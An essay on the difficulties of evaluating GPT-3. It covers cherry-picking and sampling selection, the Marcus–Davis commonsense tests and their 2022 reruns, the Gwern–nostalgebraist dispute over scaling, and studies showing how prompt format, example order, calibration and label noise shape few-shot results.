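The screening lowers the score that the tester will publish from 60% to 37.5%, which makes the model look worse than it is. It also makes the unchanged model seem to improve later. If someone reruns the 25 questions the model failed in the published test, it will answer about 8 correctly, and a third of its weaknesses will seem to have disappeared.

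The example assumes that each attempt is a new draw. At temperature 0, rerunning the same prompt produces the same text, but changing a sampling setting, removing a space or using a new version of the model can have much the same effect as a new draw.

This makes Gwern's "half" weak evidence against AI Dungeon. Retrying the failed prompts in the game would also have solved some of them, but we can't know how many without the discarded prompts. For the same reason, the 45% is weak evidence about GPT-3's common sense in general.

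Enthusiasts selected in the other direction. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a post about casual experiments with GPT-3 and AI Dungeon, warns that both tools make it natural to retry a reply or trim off the end until the transcript is interesting. An enthusiast with five tries has an 83% chance of getting at least one correct answer to a question the model answers correctly 30% of the time. A critic with five tries has a 41% chance of catching at least one mistake on a question it answers correctly 90% of the time. Both could publish a genuine transcript, but the enthusiast's would probably be about the harder question.

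### What a failure proves

A month before the article appeared, Sabeti had done an experiment that supported his point that another prompt may work better. In *GPT-3* (2020), a post about fiction, he ran four slightly different story prompts five times each to show how much the quality varied.

Gwern drew a general principle from this, that sampling can prove a model has some knowledge but cannot prove that it lacks it. The test is whether any prompt works. Gwern compares testing GPT-3 to giving a child an IQ test. A child is unlikely to do very well by accident but can easily do badly on purpose, so a low score from a child who dislikes the examiner means little. Critics should therefore try several prompts, choose suitable sampling settings and look at where the text goes wrong before claiming that a model cannot do something.

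Marcus and Davis had expected this objection. They accept that one can often reword a problem until GPT-3 solves it, but reply that nobody knows in advance which wording will work. Someone who needs the answer cannot keep rewording the question until GPT-3 gets it right, because they would have to know the answer already to recognise it.

Gwern is mostly talking about capability, and Marcus and Davis about reliability. Let s(p) be how often the model succeeds with prompt p, and w(p) the share of people who would write that prompt. Then

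$$\text{capability}=\max_p s(p), \qquad \text{reliability}=\sum_p w(p)\,s(p)$$

A failure with one prompt hardly limits how well GPT-3 can perform, since another prompt may work much better, and a success hardly raises its average performance if few people would write that prompt. GPT-3 can therefore correctly identify grape juice as safe when given the right prompt and still be a bad source of advice about drinks.

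The cranberry juice prompt puts both arguments to the test. Marcus and Davis ran the same story with four substances, and at temperature 0 GPT-3 gave almost the same ending each time:

- after bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant, the drinker is in the hospital
- after grape juice, the drinker is dead.

This fits well with their explanation that GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" because phrases like it often follow "You are very thirsty. So you drink it", whatever is in the glass. If GPT-3 had based its continuation on the ingredient, the harmless one should not have led to the worst outcome.

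But the story also leads a human reader to expect poison, since there is little other reason to mention the sniffing and the cold. Gwern advises against irrelevant details in prompts because details usually matter in human writing. And at temperature 0, every drinker would come to harm as long as harm remained the most likely ending, even if GPT-3 gave it a much lower probability after grape juice than after bleach.

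In the reworded version, Marcus and Davis introduce the story by explaining that some of the following actions have serious consequences while others are perfectly fine, and that the task is to identify the dangerous mixtures. After the story, they give two options, "a. This is a dangerous mixture" and "b. This is a safe mixture", followed by the words "The correct answer is:". GPT-3 correctly chose B.

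By Gwern's principle, this success proves that the model has the relevant knowledge, but a coin toss or a habit of picking the last option would also have been right half the time. The comparison with an IQ test works for a long test, which is hard to pass by luck, but not for a single question with two possible answers. Asking about all four substances in the same wording would have been a better check. A model that guesses gets all four right only one time in 16, and a model that always picks B gets only the grape juice right. The published runs don't include such a check.

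The reply about reliability also has a gap, because a tester can find out whether a format works in general, even though nobody can know in advance whether a wording will work for one particular question. For example, the tester could try the multiple-choice introduction on 100 mixtures with known answers, and if GPT-3 gets 95 right, use it on new ones with some confidence. Even then, the format would only help people who knew about it, and hardly anyone asking about fruit juice would think to begin by explaining that some mixtures are dangerous.

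Such testing takes many runs, and Marcus and Davis had only about 150, all through a colleague. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus admits that under these conditions they could develop at best "a pretty good hunch", as in a game of twenty questions. OpenAI was at least partly to blame for their limited access, since it was giving access to journalists at the time.

Tests can also provide some evidence that a model lacks an ability. Gwern tried to teach GPT-3 parity, the task of saying whether a string of digits contains an even or odd number of ones. GPT-3 gave the two answers almost exactly equal probability, however many solved examples the prompt contained. A better prompt might still exist, but this result is much stronger evidence than a single wrong answer.

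### The reruns of 2022

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gave a newer version of GPT-3 the six stories from the article. *My Bet* reports a score of 4.5 out of 6, with four clear successes. The drinker takes a sip to see whether grape juice ruins the taste, the host removes the legs of the table, the clothes are at the dry cleaner's, and the cigarette ash makes the lemonade bitter. Alexander gave half a point for the story about the lawyer, who still wears the bathing suit but now needs an excuse for it. He gave no points for the story about the present, in which Penny advises against a top because Jack "will like a bottom".

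Alexander saw this as part of a pattern in which Marcus publishes a list of things that a model gets wrong, and a year or two later a bigger model of the same kind gets most of them right. He had already rerun nine prompts that Marcus had used against GPT-2, and counted between five and seven successes, depending on how strict one is. He also thought the prompts caused some of the remaining failures. Given the prompt "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", GPT-3 continued with "Spanish". Marcus wanted "English", but people from New Jersey rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English. When Alexander asked instead for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered English.

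The selection effect accounts for some of the 4.5 points. Two of the four successes, the table and the cigarette, were on prompts that the original GPT-3 had already handled well at the other setting. The success on the cranberry prompt is better evidence of a real change than the one on the dry cleaner's prompt. The cranberry prompt had failed in all four earlier runs, though two of them left out the first "juice" by mistake, while the dry cleaner's prompt had only one earlier run. In the example with 100 questions, an unchanged model would get at least four out of six such failures right about 8% of the time. Selection alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for Alexander's result, though six prompts are too few to rule it out.

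Davis criticized the method because Alexander had tested only prompts that the old version got wrong, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore reran the whole set, which was 80 prompts after they removed duplicates. They used the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 at temperature 0.7. Under strict grading, they counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed replies. On Alexander's six stories, they counted three successes, two failures and one flawed reply.

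They did find that some answers had got worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that six frogs minus two plus three makes seven, but the new version answered 5. In another story, a hotel keeper says that a traveler who reaches Gloucester has gone too far. In 2020 GPT-3 inferred from a description of Gloucester's Masonic lodge that the traveler had gone too far, which Marcus and Davis called one of its more impressive successes. The new version identified the town but recommended continuing in the same direction.

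Davis and Marcus describe the overall change from 45% to 50% as a slight improvement. But the 45% combines the two settings from 2020, and the change looks different when they are separated.

| Runs | Successes |
|---|---|
| 2020, temperature 0 | 48 of 82 (59%) |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 23 of 75 (31%) |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 40 of 80 (50%) |

At the same temperature, the newer model did much better than the old one. But it did worse than the old model had at temperature 0, as 18 prompts that had succeeded in 2020 now failed and only 10 that had failed now succeeded. Neither comparison is perfect, because Summers-Stay had also used a repetition penalty and a narrower range of tokens. The first comparison is fairer, so "slight" probably understates the improvement.

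Strict grading also penalised the newer model for writing more. In one story, Tessa is on her way to adopt a dog when she meets a friend who has to give one away because Katie is allergic to it. In 2020 neither continuation had Tessa ask for the dog, and Marcus and Davis marked both as flawed. In 2022 she asked for it and took it home, as they had wanted. But GPT-3 then added that the dog and Katie had been best friends ever since, so the reply counted as a failure.

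Davis and Marcus noticed that bizarre answers had become rarer and that the new model varied less. The reply they got to the lawyer prompt and the one Alexander got began with 15 nearly identical words, even at temperature 0.7. If the model usually produces much the same text, the result of rerunning a prompt depends less on chance than it did in 2020.

Marcus agreed with Alexander that the models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He thought that Alexander's six results might be a fluke, but his main argument was that the models still had no model of the world, so he and Davis could still break them easily. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to succeed.

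Their main disagreement was over whether such mistakes show that something is missing. Alexander asked a five-year-old the same questions, and she got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, a difference of one and a half questions on a test of only 15. He argued that young children reason worse than adults without lacking any special faculty for reasoning, so a model's silly mistakes don't prove that it lacks one either. One child is a very small sample, but the argument only needs an example of someone who makes such mistakes and later grows out of them.

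### Had someone corrected the answers by hand?

By 2022 anyone at OpenAI could have read the six stories, so a correct answer might have meant that someone had corrected it, not that the model had improved. Gary Smith, an economist, suspected this in March. In January he had asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed. Two replies amounted to yes, one was no, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. When he asked twice more in March, both answers were a sensible no. GPT-3's answers to the stories about the table and the cigarette were also good. Smith had read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors, and he suggested that they had probably written good answers by hand.

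Some answers changed overnight. When Smith asked GPT-3 on March 18 whether he should grade his students with random numbers, the reply was that there was no definitive answer. On March 19, the reply was that he should not. The answer stayed the same each time he repeated the question on the same day, which seemed to rule out chance as the cause of the change.

People who tried Smith's questions found that the answers from March 18 matched one version of the model, text-davinci-001, and those from March 19 matched the next, text-davinci-002, so Smith had apparently switched versions without noticing. The contractors were the ones who had helped train InstructGPT, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company did not hire anyone to edit generated answers. Smith accepted that he had been mistaken.

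The model could still have been trained on the published examples, and Marcus pointed out that OpenAI kept its training data secret. Alexander had tried to test for this when he reran the nine GPT-2 prompts. He also gave the model a conceptually similar version of each, and concluded that OpenAI had not added Marcus's examples by hand. He does not print these extra prompts or mention doing the same for the six GPT-3 stories. Still, it was the right kind of check, because a memorised answer should not carry over to a new story.

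The same dispute arose again over the next model, GPT-4. *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's post correctly after a single instruction to complete them in 50 words or less, so nobody had to find a special wording for each story.

One commenter strongly suspected that OpenAI had included the questions in GPT-4's training data. Another replied that blog posts about the questions mostly contain GPT-3's bad continuations, so a model that just copied its training text should have repeated the mistakes. That argument is weaker for the article by Marcus and Davis, which also explains some of the right answers, such as tipping the table on its side. A third commenter reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well.

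## Two experienced users who disagreed about GPT-3

An enthusiast could blame Marcus and Davis's verdict on inexperience, since they had never used GPT-3 directly, but couldn't say the same of nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger with a background in machine learning. He had used GPT-2 since soon after its release, trained it further on at least 11 collections of text, and used it to build a bot that had written more than 5,000 Tumblr posts. Gwern had also used GPT-2 extensively, mostly for poetry. When OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, nostalgebraist was disappointed and Gwern was impressed. Both later tried GPT-3 and kept their opinions.

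### A verdict on the paper

nostalgebraist (2020) wrote his post immediately after the paper came out, before he could use GPT-3. He called it a disappointing paper about what was just a bigger GPT-2. In his view, GPT-2 had been important because it showed how much a model improves when it simply grows. By 2020 everyone in the field knew that, so showing it again with 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion was much less interesting.

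The scores did not impress him either. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests that researchers created because models had become too good at the previous set, GPT-3 did only fairly well. One solved example in the prompt raised its score, but further examples hardly helped. He also found the scores hard to interpret, since the examples might only indicate which task to do. In his own work, he got better results by spending a few days preparing training data for a task than he could get without such data.

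His low opinion of the tests came partly from his high opinion of GPT-2. He compared himself to a dog owner who never doubted that dogs feel empathy, but reads a study claiming to show it and thinks the experiment is bad. He found one result most remarkable, though Brown and colleagues barely discussed it. They told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence with the word. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles." They reported only six tries, all successful, although they had tested some 40 other tasks much more thoroughly.

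In a later review of his post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it but withdrew his complaint that the model did not deserve the name GPT-3. He also admitted that he had thought few-shot prompts were just a demonstration that nobody would use in practice. He was "blindsided" when OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outsiders as a model to prompt.

His reaction was common. Gwern (2022), in *scaling hypothesis revisited*, recalled that most people were disappointed when the GPT-3 paper appeared, and that opinion changed over the next half year as people saw what GPT-3 wrote.

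### Reading until one is good

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern found it odd that the standard tests largely missed the improvement. Nobody could guess from a LAMBADA score that GPT-3 would write funny parodies. Gwern therefore urged people to read samples, and published a large collection of them after a week with the model (Gwern, 2020).

Gwern measured the improvement by estimating how many outputs one has to read, on average, to find one worth showing. For poetry, it was a few hundred with the smallest GPT-2 and 50 to 100 with the largest. With GPT-3 it was between 3 and 5, "once the prompt is dialed in". The share of outputs worth showing had therefore risen from 1–2% with the largest GPT-2 to 20–33% with GPT-3.

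This measure makes sense for a writer who will choose among outputs anyway, because it shows how much they must read to get a good poem. It also works for tasks with no correct answer, which most benchmarks can't handle. But it measures Gwern's taste and prompts together with the model. The GPT-2 models had extra training on poetry, which makes GPT-3's result more impressive, but the count starts only after someone has found a good prompt. When Gwern tried literary parodies, GPT-3 kept drifting into one-line reviews of famous novels or fan fiction with self-indulgent prefaces. It stayed on task only after Gwern had written the first two or three sentences of a parody.

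Readers of the published collection cannot see those failures. Gwern openly described the samples as curated and carefully prompted, and guessed that they were roughly the best of two on average. Gwern changed prompts and settings along the way and did not edit the model's text, but sometimes deleted a whole section and regenerated it.

Even picking the best of two adds up in a long text. If half of a model's replies in a dialogue are good, and the user regenerates every bad one until it is good, ten good replies in a row take about 20 attempts. Without selection, only one dialogue in 1,024 would have ten good replies out of ten.

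nostalgebraist's bot selected too. It wrote 10 to 20 candidates for each post, and a second model picked one that readers would probably like, so his followers on Tumblr also saw GPT-2 at its best.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021) explained a different objection to Gwern's measure by comparing it to a math test. A student who gets half the answers right probably knows about half the material. A language model with the same score might be able to solve every problem but fail when the question is worded "solve for X" instead of "find X". It might also be imitating a mediocre student, in which case it would follow one mistake with more to match that role. The share of good outputs is therefore a poor measure of what the model knows.

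### One title, four openings

Sabeti's fiction experiment in *GPT-3* shows how easily a prompt can put the model in such a role. He made up a title, "They Come From The Earth", and an author, John Vickersonik, and changed only the line above them. The first version described the story as "award winning", and the second described it as just a short story. The third read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy", and the fourth attributed the story to fanfiction.net, a website for amateur fiction.

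He used the same settings for every prompt and published the first five stories from each. He expected the quality to fall in this order, and thought it did. In one of the "award winning" stories, a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In one from "fanfiction.net", children find cockroaches in the dirt and their parents call scientists "right away to come check it out." The fanfiction.net stories also had more mistakes in spelling and grammar.

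If one person started with the first of these lines and another with the last, they could easily disagree about how well GPT-3 writes, even if both published everything they got. Someone who writes "plz enjoy" in a prompt unintentionally asks for a story by a person who writes like that.

The experiment is too small to show how large the effect is. Sabeti judged the stories himself and knew which prompt had produced each one. The groups also overlap in quality. One fanfiction.net story, about a hunter who hears something squishing towards him as he is about to cook a can of beans, is arguably better than the "award winning" story that rambles about death, horror and insanity. A fairer test would have shuffled the stories and asked other people to rate them.

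Sabeti said the experiment involved no cherry-picking, but he left out 4 of 24 outputs because they were not stories. One type was a summary of a story, and another was a copyright notice. Gwern would have counted all four as failures.

### Opposite readings of the same graphs

In the comments on the 2020 post, Gwern compared nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the proverbial referee who rejects a paper because it isn't about his own interests. When nostalgebraist asked what he had missed, Gwern accused him of feigning ignorance. A commenter called dxu then continued the argument more productively.

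dxu thought the important question was what the results implied about larger models. nostalgebraist replied that on many tests the few-shot scores had almost stopped rising by 175 billion parameters, while still well below the scores of models trained for the task. dxu listed eight tasks, including simple arithmetic, on which smaller models had made little or no progress but scores rose sharply at some larger size.

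nostalgebraist and dxu were looking at the same eight graphs. nostalgebraist had already dismissed three because the scores jumped around so much that the trend could have been steep or nearly flat. On a test called ANLI, he saw a curve that had mostly leveled off, while dxu saw a sudden jump in the third and last round of questions. Several of dxu's jumps appear only in the largest model, so each rests on a single data point. A jump like that could be a new ability or noise, and telling which would require a larger model or repeated tests.

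Better prompts did resolve the case of Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With Brown and colleagues' prompt, GPT-3 scored no better than chance, and nostalgebraist had named it as a test where GPT-3 seemed unlikely to catch up with specially trained models. According to Gwern, better prompts raised the score to over 70%, compared with 85% for the best specially trained model. The flat curve had therefore reflected the prompt at least as much as the model. By 2021 nostalgebraist agreed that the paper's prompt for this test had been very poor.

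They also disagreed about the future, but more narrowly than the comments suggest. nost accepted that larger models would keep getting better at predicting text, and that a perfect predictor would need a large fraction of all human abilities. But he doubted that an affordable increase in size would make models noticeably smarter. Gwern thought the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 already had, since GPT-3 could do things that GPT-2 could not. Gwern also pointed out that GPT-3 had cost very little compared with other large scientific projects, and that the curves of prediction against model size showed no sign of bending, a trend that even someone who found GPT-3 mediocre could find alarming.

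### Fewer mistakes or new abilities

By the time he wrote the 2021 post, nostalgebraist had used GPT-3 himself. He thought that greater size mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have, making them more reliable and easier to access. In his experience, larger models wrote for longer before producing something no person would write, but their mistakes were just as senseless.

In his example, GPT-3 first copies Wikipedia's article on the sixth Harry Potter film almost word for word. It then makes up a plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing, and ends with a review that recommends the film for its action and humor. He had to read plenty of acceptable text to find this failure. Gwern also selected the examples in his collection, choosing successes, so neither source shows what GPT-3 usually wrote.

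He also suspected that testers underrated small models. OpenAI researchers had asked models of various sizes to name the first and second presidents of the United States, and concluded that models with 100 million parameters answer "George Washington" for every president. Instead, nost gave GPT-2 a list of presidents with their dates in office and looked at its predictions for each next name. The small versions were not good at this, but the right name was often among their ten most likely predictions.

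This uses Gwern's argument about failed prompts to challenge Gwern's conclusion. If a bad prompt can hide what GPT-3 can do, it can also hide what GPT-2 can do. A tester who spends a week working on prompts for GPT-3 but gives GPT-2 the first one that comes to mind will overestimate the difference between the models. nostalgebraist admitted, though, that more work on prompts would probably not have improved the smallest GPT-2's output much.

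He also noted that GPT-3, with few-shot prompts, did about as well on most of the paper's tests as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had extra training on each task. He argued that either the prompts had revealed only a fraction of what GPT-3 could do, or its extra size had added very little. He first wrote that nobody knew which, but later corrected himself because of a March 2021 paper that used training to find the best prompts. With those prompts, GPT models did about as well as BERT models of similar size. This suggests that prompts written by hand had missed a lot, but he knew of no such test on a model as large as GPT-3.

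A reply by janus, another experienced GPT-3 user, shows how gradual improvement can still look like a leap. Suppose that a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will almost never finish. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. If e is the chance of a fatal mistake at each token and N is the number of tokens, the share of successful texts is

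$$s=(1-e)^N$$

We can apply the same formula to Gwern's estimates. The table assumes that each poem has 100 tokens and that poems are rejected only for fatal mistakes. Neither assumption is quite true, since poems vary in length and Gwern must also have rejected some for being dull.

| Poems read per good one | Share that are good | Fatal mistakes per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (GPT-2) | 1% | 4.5% |
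| 50 (GPT-2) | 2% | 3.8% |
| 5 (GPT-3) | 20% | 1.6% |
| 3 (GPT-3) | 33% | 1.1% |

Needing 5 attempts instead of 100 to get a good poem is a twentyfold improvement for the user, but it takes only about a threefold reduction in mistakes. For long texts, the threefold figure hardly depends on length. Gwern could therefore experience GPT-3 as a different kind of tool while nostalgebraist saw the same old mistakes less often, and both could be describing the same change.

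### What later models settled

Prompting turned out to be practical. nostalgebraist had expected people to always prefer a model trained for their task, but most people now use language models just by writing to them. Training still mattered, though, since the models they use are instruction-tuned.

nost's forecast about reasoning was wrong. He had predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. He thought they would more often produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but that this would achieve little. Language models now solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, so sounding right is not enough. He had already noticed some evidence against his view in 2021, when preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed scores on two tasks rising suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

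Gwern's forecast did better. Gwern had asked whether people would soon be discussing models 100 times larger, trained on video and images as well as text, at the center of a system that plans and learns thousands of tasks such as coding. An editor's note from October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes."

The part about size is the least certain. According to Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-3, but the leading models at the end of 2024 were about a tenth the size of GPT-4. Willison (2024) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that larger models had been gaining less on difficult tests, but thought progress was continuing because newer methods, such as those behind OpenAI's o3, also use more computation while answering. Later models therefore confirm Gwern's optimism about the technology,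 but are weak evidence about what a much larger but otherwise unchanged GPT-3 could have done.

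## How the examples in a prompt change the answers

nostalgebraist had found GPT-3's few-shot scores hard to interpret, because the examples in a prompt might only show the model which task to do. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested this idea on translation from French to English. They compared the GPT-3 paper's prompt format with a plainer one, which had the word "French", a colon and the sentence to translate, then the word "English" and a colon on the next line. They ran both on Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one.

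| Format | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 paper | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-3 paper | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Plain colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |

On Curie, the plain format with no examples clearly beat the paper's format with ten examples, but on Babbage it scored slightly lower. Adding ten examples raised Curie's score by 9.2 points in the paper's format but only 0.1 in the plain one, so the examples seem mostly to have made up for an unclear layout.

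A single example in the plain format lowered the score of both models by more than 5 points. When Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs, they found that GPT-3 was treating the example as part of a continuous narrative. Suppose the example is about a minister who resigns, and the next French sentence is about a train. A model that treats the two as one story may bring the minister into the second translation. Ten unrelated sentences don't look like a story, which would explain why the scores recovered.

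Reynolds and McDonell tested only this one task, for lack of time and money. They also could not reproduce OpenAI's published scores, which were 31.4 with one example and 38.3 with 64 for the model they took to be Curie. The 64-example score is higher than any they achieved. Their results show that a prompt without examples can do much better than people had assumed, but not that examples are useless for translation.

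### Which examples, in which order

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, kept the prompt format fixed and changed the examples. Their main test was SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews that the model has to label Positive or Negative. They tested a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with ten sets of four solved examples, putting each set in all 24 possible orders. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%.

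Changing the order of just two examples can change a model's score. When a negative review of a Disney sequel came before a positive review of a quiet independent film, the model scored 88.5%. With the reviews swapped, it scored 51.3%. Two testers who used the same examples in a different order could therefore disagree about whether the model understands film reviews.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to three biases. Majority-label bias is the tendency to give the answer that appears most often in the examples. With one example there is only one answer to repeat, and the model often repeats it. On DBPedia, a test that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. (Sabeti's trouble with "How" questions had a related cause, an opening word that only his nonsense examples shared.)

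Recency bias is a model's tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, so the order of the examples matters even when the examples stay the same. This bias can outweigh the most common answer in the examples. After three positive reviews and a final negative one, the model labeled nearly 90% of new reviews Negative.

Common-token bias is a model's tendency to choose words that were common in its training text. DBPedia has the same number of entries for each topic, but GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". A tester could change the score just by renaming a topic.

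### Correcting the bias

To measure the combined bias of a prompt, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 an input with no content. They used a prompt with one negative and one positive example and put "N/A" in place of the new review. GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%. Since "N/A" expresses no opinion, the excess over 50% must come from the prompt and the model's own preferences. They then divided each label's probability by its probability on the empty input. If pₖ is the probability of label k for a real review and cₖ is its probability for the empty input, the corrected probability is

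$$q_k=\frac{p_k/c_k}{\sum_j p_j/c_j}$$

Suppose GPT-3 gives a review a 58% chance of being Positive. Dividing gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for Positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for Negative. Positive's share of the total is now 46%, so the label changes to Negative.

| Input | Positive before | Positive after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 61.8% | 50% | Tie |
| First review | 58% | 46.0% | Changes to Negative |
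| Second review | 70% | 59.1% | Stays Positive |

With two labels, the correction amounts to raising the threshold for Positive from 50% to 61.8%. It never changes which of two reviews the model rates as more positive, so it can help only if the model already ranks reviews fairly well. Zhao and colleagues show that GPT-3 ranked them well for one prompt. It called far too many reviews Positive at the ordinary 50% threshold, but a threshold of 68% would have given an accuracy of 94%.

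The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points. On AGNews, a test of sorting news stories by topic, the largest GPT-3 rose from 43.9% to 73.9% with no examples in the prompt. The version with 2.7 billion parameters reached 63.2% after correction, 19 points above the uncorrected score of the largest model, which is 65 times its size. A tester who corrected only the smaller model could rank the two in the wrong order. The gains were small when there was little bias to remove. With four examples on SST-2, the largest model rose from 93.6% to 94.3%.

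Most people who talk to a chatbot cannot apply this method. It requires the probabilities behind the reply and a fixed list of permitted answers, and a conversation has no such list.

### Whether a good order works for another model

An order of examples that works well on one model can work badly on another, so testers can't rely on sharing a good one. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 and several of GPT-3. They tried all 24 orders of four film reviews on each model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down.

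They also ranked the orders from best to worst for each model and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two models have the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters was 0.05.

That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ranking of orders for the largest model is probably mostly noise. The model averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, or one or two of the 256 test sentences Lu and colleagues used. Someone using it to label film reviews did not need to look for a good order. But size did not solve the problem on every task. When the same model had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, the standard deviation was 7.3 points.

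Lu and colleagues also compared patterns of labels, such as two negative examples followed by two positive ones. Good patterns did not transfer between models either, which suggests that recency bias is only part of the explanation. If every model just repeated the last label, the same patterns should fail in all of them. When an order did fail, the model usually gave nearly all inputs the same label, as Zhao and colleagues describe. But large differences between orders remained after Lu and colleagues applied the correction for bias.

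Their solution was to have the model write its own test sentences. They tried each order of the examples on these sentences and kept the orders that produced the most even mix of labels. This improved accuracy by an average of 13% relative to the starting score, without any more solved examples. The method relies on the correct labels being roughly evenly mixed. If 90% of the real reviews were positive, it could select an order that gets many of them wrong.

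*Order Matters* (2025) compared the effect of the order of examples in a prompt with the effect of which examples are chosen. It found that order has a significant effect and that universally good orders are hard to identify.

### Examples with wrong answers

Replacing the correct answers in a prompt's examples with random ones did little damage in one study, though it should do a lot if examples teach a model how to do a task. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models on up to 26 tests, using prompts with 16 examples. They randomized the labels, so an enthusiastic review might be followed by "negative". For nearly all the models, accuracy fell by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points when sorting texts into categories and 1.7 points on multiple-choice questions.

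Other changes did more harm. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points for most of the models they tried. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. When they left out the labels or the texts, so that the examples were no longer pairs, the models did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. The examples apparently helped by showing what kind of text the input would be, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

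Some losses were larger than the averages Min and colleagues reported. One model lost nearly 14 points on sentences from financial news. Random labels are also a fairly mild test, because with only two to choose from, about half will be right by chance. When they made every label wrong, several models still kept at least 92% of the benefit of the examples, but one lost nearly 10 points when sorting texts.

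*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels on the examples in the prompt, so that every positive text was labeled "negative" and every negative text "positive". Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of larger models, measured against the true labels, fell well below 50%. A model that ignored the labels could not do that badly on a test with two answers, so the larger models must have learned the reversed rule from the examples. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that small models cannot reverse the meaning of their labels.

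### Teaching a task or identifying it

Reynolds and McDonell argue that examples mainly help with "task location". In their view, GPT-3 learned many tasks in training, and the examples indicate which one the user means. Translation is their clearest case, since ten sentences are too few to teach anyone French. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes examples in much the same way, as a way to get a model to select the right background knowledge.

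Min and colleagues think that whether models learn new tasks from the examples in a prompt depends on what counts as learning. Their results suggest that the models did not pick up the connection between texts and labels, but did adapt to the format and the set of possible answers, which counts as learning under a broader definition.

But random labels can't show that a model ignores the connection. Suppose a model starts out 999 to 1 in favor of the usual meaning of "positive" over the reversed one, and assumes that 90% of the labels in a prompt are correct. Each label that fits the usual meaning multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each one that contradicts it divides them by 9. After m labels that fit and n that do not,

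$$\text{odds of the usual meaning}=999\times 9^{\,m-n}$$

Sixteen random labels will include about eight of each, which leaves the odds at 999 to 1 in favor of the usual meaning. The model then gives the usual answers, and the labels seem to have had no effect. But four reversed labels shift the odds to nearly 7 to 1 in favor of the reversed meaning. The numbers are invented, but they show that a model could use every label and still produce both results.

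Even this model is only choosing between two meanings it already had. One could describe nearly any success with examples this way, since "apply whatever rule the examples follow" is itself a task a model can learn in training. It is easier to test whether the model can do the task with a differently worded prompt and no examples.

A forum comment on nostalgebraist's 2021 post provides such a test. An experienced GPT-3 user had asked the model to sort lists of five whole numbers.

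| Prompt | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Description in ordinary English | 28% |
| Ten solved examples | 50% |
| No examples, written like Python documentation | 76% |

The Python prompt contained no additional information about how to sort, so GPT-3 did not need the examples to learn how to sort. But nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3 had a general sorting procedure and suspected that it was relying on compressed memories of many programming tutorials with short lists. If so, the Python prompt worked because it looked like a tutorial, and the 76% result is weak evidence of how well GPT-3 would sort longer lists.

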